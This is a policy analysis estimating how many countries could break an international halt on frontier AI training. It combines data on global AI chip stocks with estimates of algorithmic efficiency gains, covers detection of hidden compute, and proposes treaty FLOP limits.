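The best-known count of countries with AI computing comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at Oxford and the Australian National University. They looked at which governments have AI chips on their own territory and could therefore regulate them. TIME reported that they found GPUs for hire in only 30 countries. Their 2025 update found 32, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, or 33, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Voronoi reports that 24 of the 33 have chips suitable for training advanced models.

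These numbers cover only chips that cloud companies rent to the public. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the same restriction, partly because owners of private and government clusters often publish no data. A cloud count leaves out machines such as Germany's JUPITER and includes many governments that host chips without controlling them. The Decoder reports that American companies operate 87 of the world's AI hubs.

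Epoch AI publishes shares of computing power instead of counts of countries, and its datasets answer several different questions.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Where can customers rent AI chips? | 32 or 33 countries |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Where have chips gone since 2022? | 72% to the US, about 10% to China |
| Epoch AI, clusters in May 2025 | Where are the known large clusters? | About 75% in the US, 15% in China |
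| Epoch AI, chip owners | Who owns the chips? | Five American companies own about 71% |
| Poleg | Whose developers trained the largest models? | Almost entirely American and Chinese ones |

Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. Poleg assigns computing to the developer's country and splits it equally when a model has developers in several countries.

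All of these sources put the United States and China far ahead, but a small share can be enough to break a halt. A Grok 4 cluster would take only 0.85% of the world's AI computing power, by Stanford HAI's total. A country with that much could be grouped under "other" on a chart. Stanford HAI also found that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, the same cluster will take about a quarter of one percent within a year.

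### The frontier moves away while the cost of reaching it falls

Two trends determine how many states can keep up. Developers' largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at fourfold a year over the past decade, of which about 1.5-fold came from cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold from higher spending. If spending keeps growing at that pace, a developer that bought $4.3 billion of chips to match Grok 4 in 2025 would need about $67 billion of chips by 2028. South Korea's whole frontier program has a budget of $3.5 billion. The race thus keeps the leading group small.

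Better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several tests. In a race, these gains also help the leaders, so followers stay behind even as they become more efficient.

Under a halt, the largest training runs stop growing fivefold a year, so the number of states that can match the frontier depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed. Suppose a government has 6,000 H100s and the frontier is Grok 4's 145,000. After three more years of racing, the government would need 145,000 × 125, or about 18 million chips, for a run of the leading size. After three years of a halt in which methods improved threefold a year, it could train a model as good as Grok 4 with 145,000 ÷ 27, or about 5,400 chips,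 fewer than it already has.

### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of the yearly fall range from about threefold to sixtyfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated threefold in 2024, using models released between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's reports mostly use that figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold and that a separate study of prices found about threefold.

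Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of sixfold. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is the score, F is the FLOP used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

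The weak point is k, because its estimate rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, the post finds each new model that reached it with less computing than any before, and measures how fast the requirement fell. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about sixtyfold. One useful check is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the computing, a rate of roughly fortyfold a year.

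The method is sensitive to outliers. One score gave a fall of 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computing, reached it about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used much less. That difference did not reflect a week's progress. After testing the effect of such outliers, the post concludes that they were not the main cause of the high rates. Its guess, based on these results and earlier studies, is twentyfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

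A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised two better objections. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models use less computing in training partly because they use more when they answer. The critic still forecast that the computing needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2 would fall about 13-fold by September 2026, compared with the post's forecast of 20-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so the forecasts are hard to score.

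Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. It argues that much of the gain probably comes from better data, including distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capability and took 3% as much computing to train.

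People would keep using today's best models during a halt, so a state could cheaply copy much of their ability through distillation. But a distilled model does not normally surpass the original, and a state would have to surpass it to break the halt. The highest rates are therefore a better guide to how fast states could reach the old frontier, while rates of three to six are a better guide to how fast they could pass it.

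### The count during a halt

The next table starts from Grok 4's 145,000 H100s and shows how many a state would need to train an equally good model in 100 days, followed by the number of states that would have enough. The count uses the stocks in the first table, including South Korea's order for 2027, and assumes that nobody else buys more. The higher counts add the Emirates if they took over American-run chips, India if its government gathered its scattered ones, and Russia if its larger estimate is right. The first column of results assumes that, because of research restrictions, the requirement falls to a third every three years instead of every year.

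| Years into the halt | Threefold, slowed to a third | Threefold | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 (2–3 states) | 145,000 (2–3) | 145,000 (2–3) | 145,000 (2–3) |
| 1 | 100,000 (2–3) | 48,000 (2–3) | 24,000 (4–7) | 7,300 (8–11) |
| 2 | 70,000 (2–3) | 16,000 (4–7) | 4,000 (11–13) | 360 (25–40) |
| 3 | 48,000 (2–3) | 5,400 (11–13) | 670 (25–40) | 18 (almost any) |
| 5 | 23,000 (4–7) | 600 (25–40) | 19 (almost any) | 1 (almost any) |

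At the threefold rate, the group roughly doubles in the second year and again in the third. MIRI's "couple of years" before a third country catches up fits the second year well. At the sixfold rate, the same growth happens about a year earlier.

The table overstates what the states could do, because it counts chips for one successful run, with none for experiments, and assumes that each state has a team good enough to use the best methods. If the real frontier matches the estimated largest runs of mid-2026, the dates are also later, by about 18 months at the threefold rate and 11 months at the sixfold rate.

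Detection gets harder as the requirement falls. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes use, and think a state could probably hide a site of that size. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW. After three years at the threefold rate, a state could therefore fit a Grok 4-class run into one ordinary-looking building.

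### What would slow the growth or speed it up

The time a state needs depends on the gap it starts with and on two yearly rates:

t = ln(N/S) ÷ ln(e × c)

Here N is the number of chips needed at the start, S is the state's own stock, e is the yearly improvement in methods, and c is the factor by which its stock grows or shrinks each year. Saudi Arabia's 12,000 H100-equivalents are about a twelfth of a Grok 4 cluster, which gives these times:

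| Case | e | c | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve, stock stays the same | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| A tenth of the chips fail each year | 3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Research restrictions work | 1.44 | 1 | 6.8 |
| Restrictions work and a tenth of the chips fail | 1.44 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| Imports double the stock each year | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |

Ageing chips make little difference when methods improve quickly. A government that lost half its chips every year would still make progress if methods improved threefold a year. Chip failures matter much more once restrictions on research slow that improvement. If methods improved 1.44-fold a year and a quarter of the chips failed annually, Saudi Arabia would need about 32 years. Controls on chip production also matter more in that case, because they keep a state from replacing the chips that fail. A halt therefore benefits most from controlling both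 chips and research.

It is uncertain whether restrictions could slow research to a third of its pace. That figure matches a MIRI researcher's guess about what would happen if the top 500 people stopped work. Much research on methods needs only a few chips, so some would probably continue despite a ban. But according to Epoch AI, some methods help far more in large runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may come from developers scaling up a few good ideas. The transformer, for example, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If a halt stopped large runs, that source of progress would end for everyone who complied. Improvements in data would continue unless the ban covered them too.

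Chip exports increase the number of states that could break a halt faster than anything except better methods. Voronoi reports that American companies supply over 95% of the world's AI accelerators and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. Washington could therefore hold c at or below 1 for most states, at least until Huawei exports in volume or South Korean firms build chips for training.

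Without a halt, many more states will soon host enough chips. Europe 2031 lists announced sites of a gigawatt or more in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. By 2031 it forecasts sites of that size in France and Portugal, and of more than 500 MW in the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. If the chips use as much power as those in Humain's Blackwell order, 500 MW would be enough for three Grok 4 clusters. If companies built all of these sites, 16 states, including the United States and China, would host enough chips without any improvement in methods. Many of the projects will probably be delayed or scaled down.

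Which states first become able to break a halt depends largely on how quickly they let companies build. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the Emirates as the most competitive places for large data centres, mainly because big projects finish fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India sped up by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. Germany, where projects take longest, comes last. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site less than a one-year delay would. Changes in planning permits alone could make a list of future capable states drawn up today wrong within a couple of years.

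### Two states, a dozen, or too many to count

The best evidence about the present supports the view that only two states matter. The United States and China own nearly all the chips, train nearly all the largest models and are the only states that could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days on chips they control. Other contenders are far smaller. BCG reports that in early 2026 Mistral had about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, valuation and total capital raised. A US–China agreement would also place the two main sources of AI chips under governments that want the halt to last. The case for counting only these two states weakens if the halt goes on for more than a year or two, or if the Emirates take control of the chips on their soil.

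The case for a dozen or so states is mostly about the medium term. At the threefold rate, 11 to 13 states could match Grok 4 after three years even if almost nobody bought more chips. BCG treats the European Union, Japan, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom as a second tier with real strengths. Some of the second tier are combining forces, as Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha did in a $20 billion deal. The number of states that matter for enforcement is also about a dozen or slightly more, since the Netherlands and Taiwan belong on the list whatever models they can train. But most of these states depend on American chips, so the United States could keep several of them off the list by refusing to sell.

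If research cuts the computing requirement three- to sixfold a year and restrictions work even partly, a count of the states that could break a halt will stay useful for at least a few years. The argument that any count will soon be meaningless relies on higher estimates of progress, which include distillation and test-tuning, neither of which takes a state past the frontier. At twentyfold a year, three years of research would cut the requirement to 18 chips, just above the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Scher and Thiergart hold a milder version of this view, expecting that verification will probably have to cover much more computing over time than the 50 largest data centres. This has already happened at the bottom of the scale, where some 25 states can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

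Governments could limit the number of states able to break a halt by lowering the treaty's limits as methods improve, which Scher and colleagues allow for. At the threefold rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have to fall to about 4×10²² after three years to rule out equally capable models. At the sixfold rate, it would have to fall to about 5×10²¹, below the size at which developers need any approval under the draft. University labs would then need permission for experiments they can now run freely.
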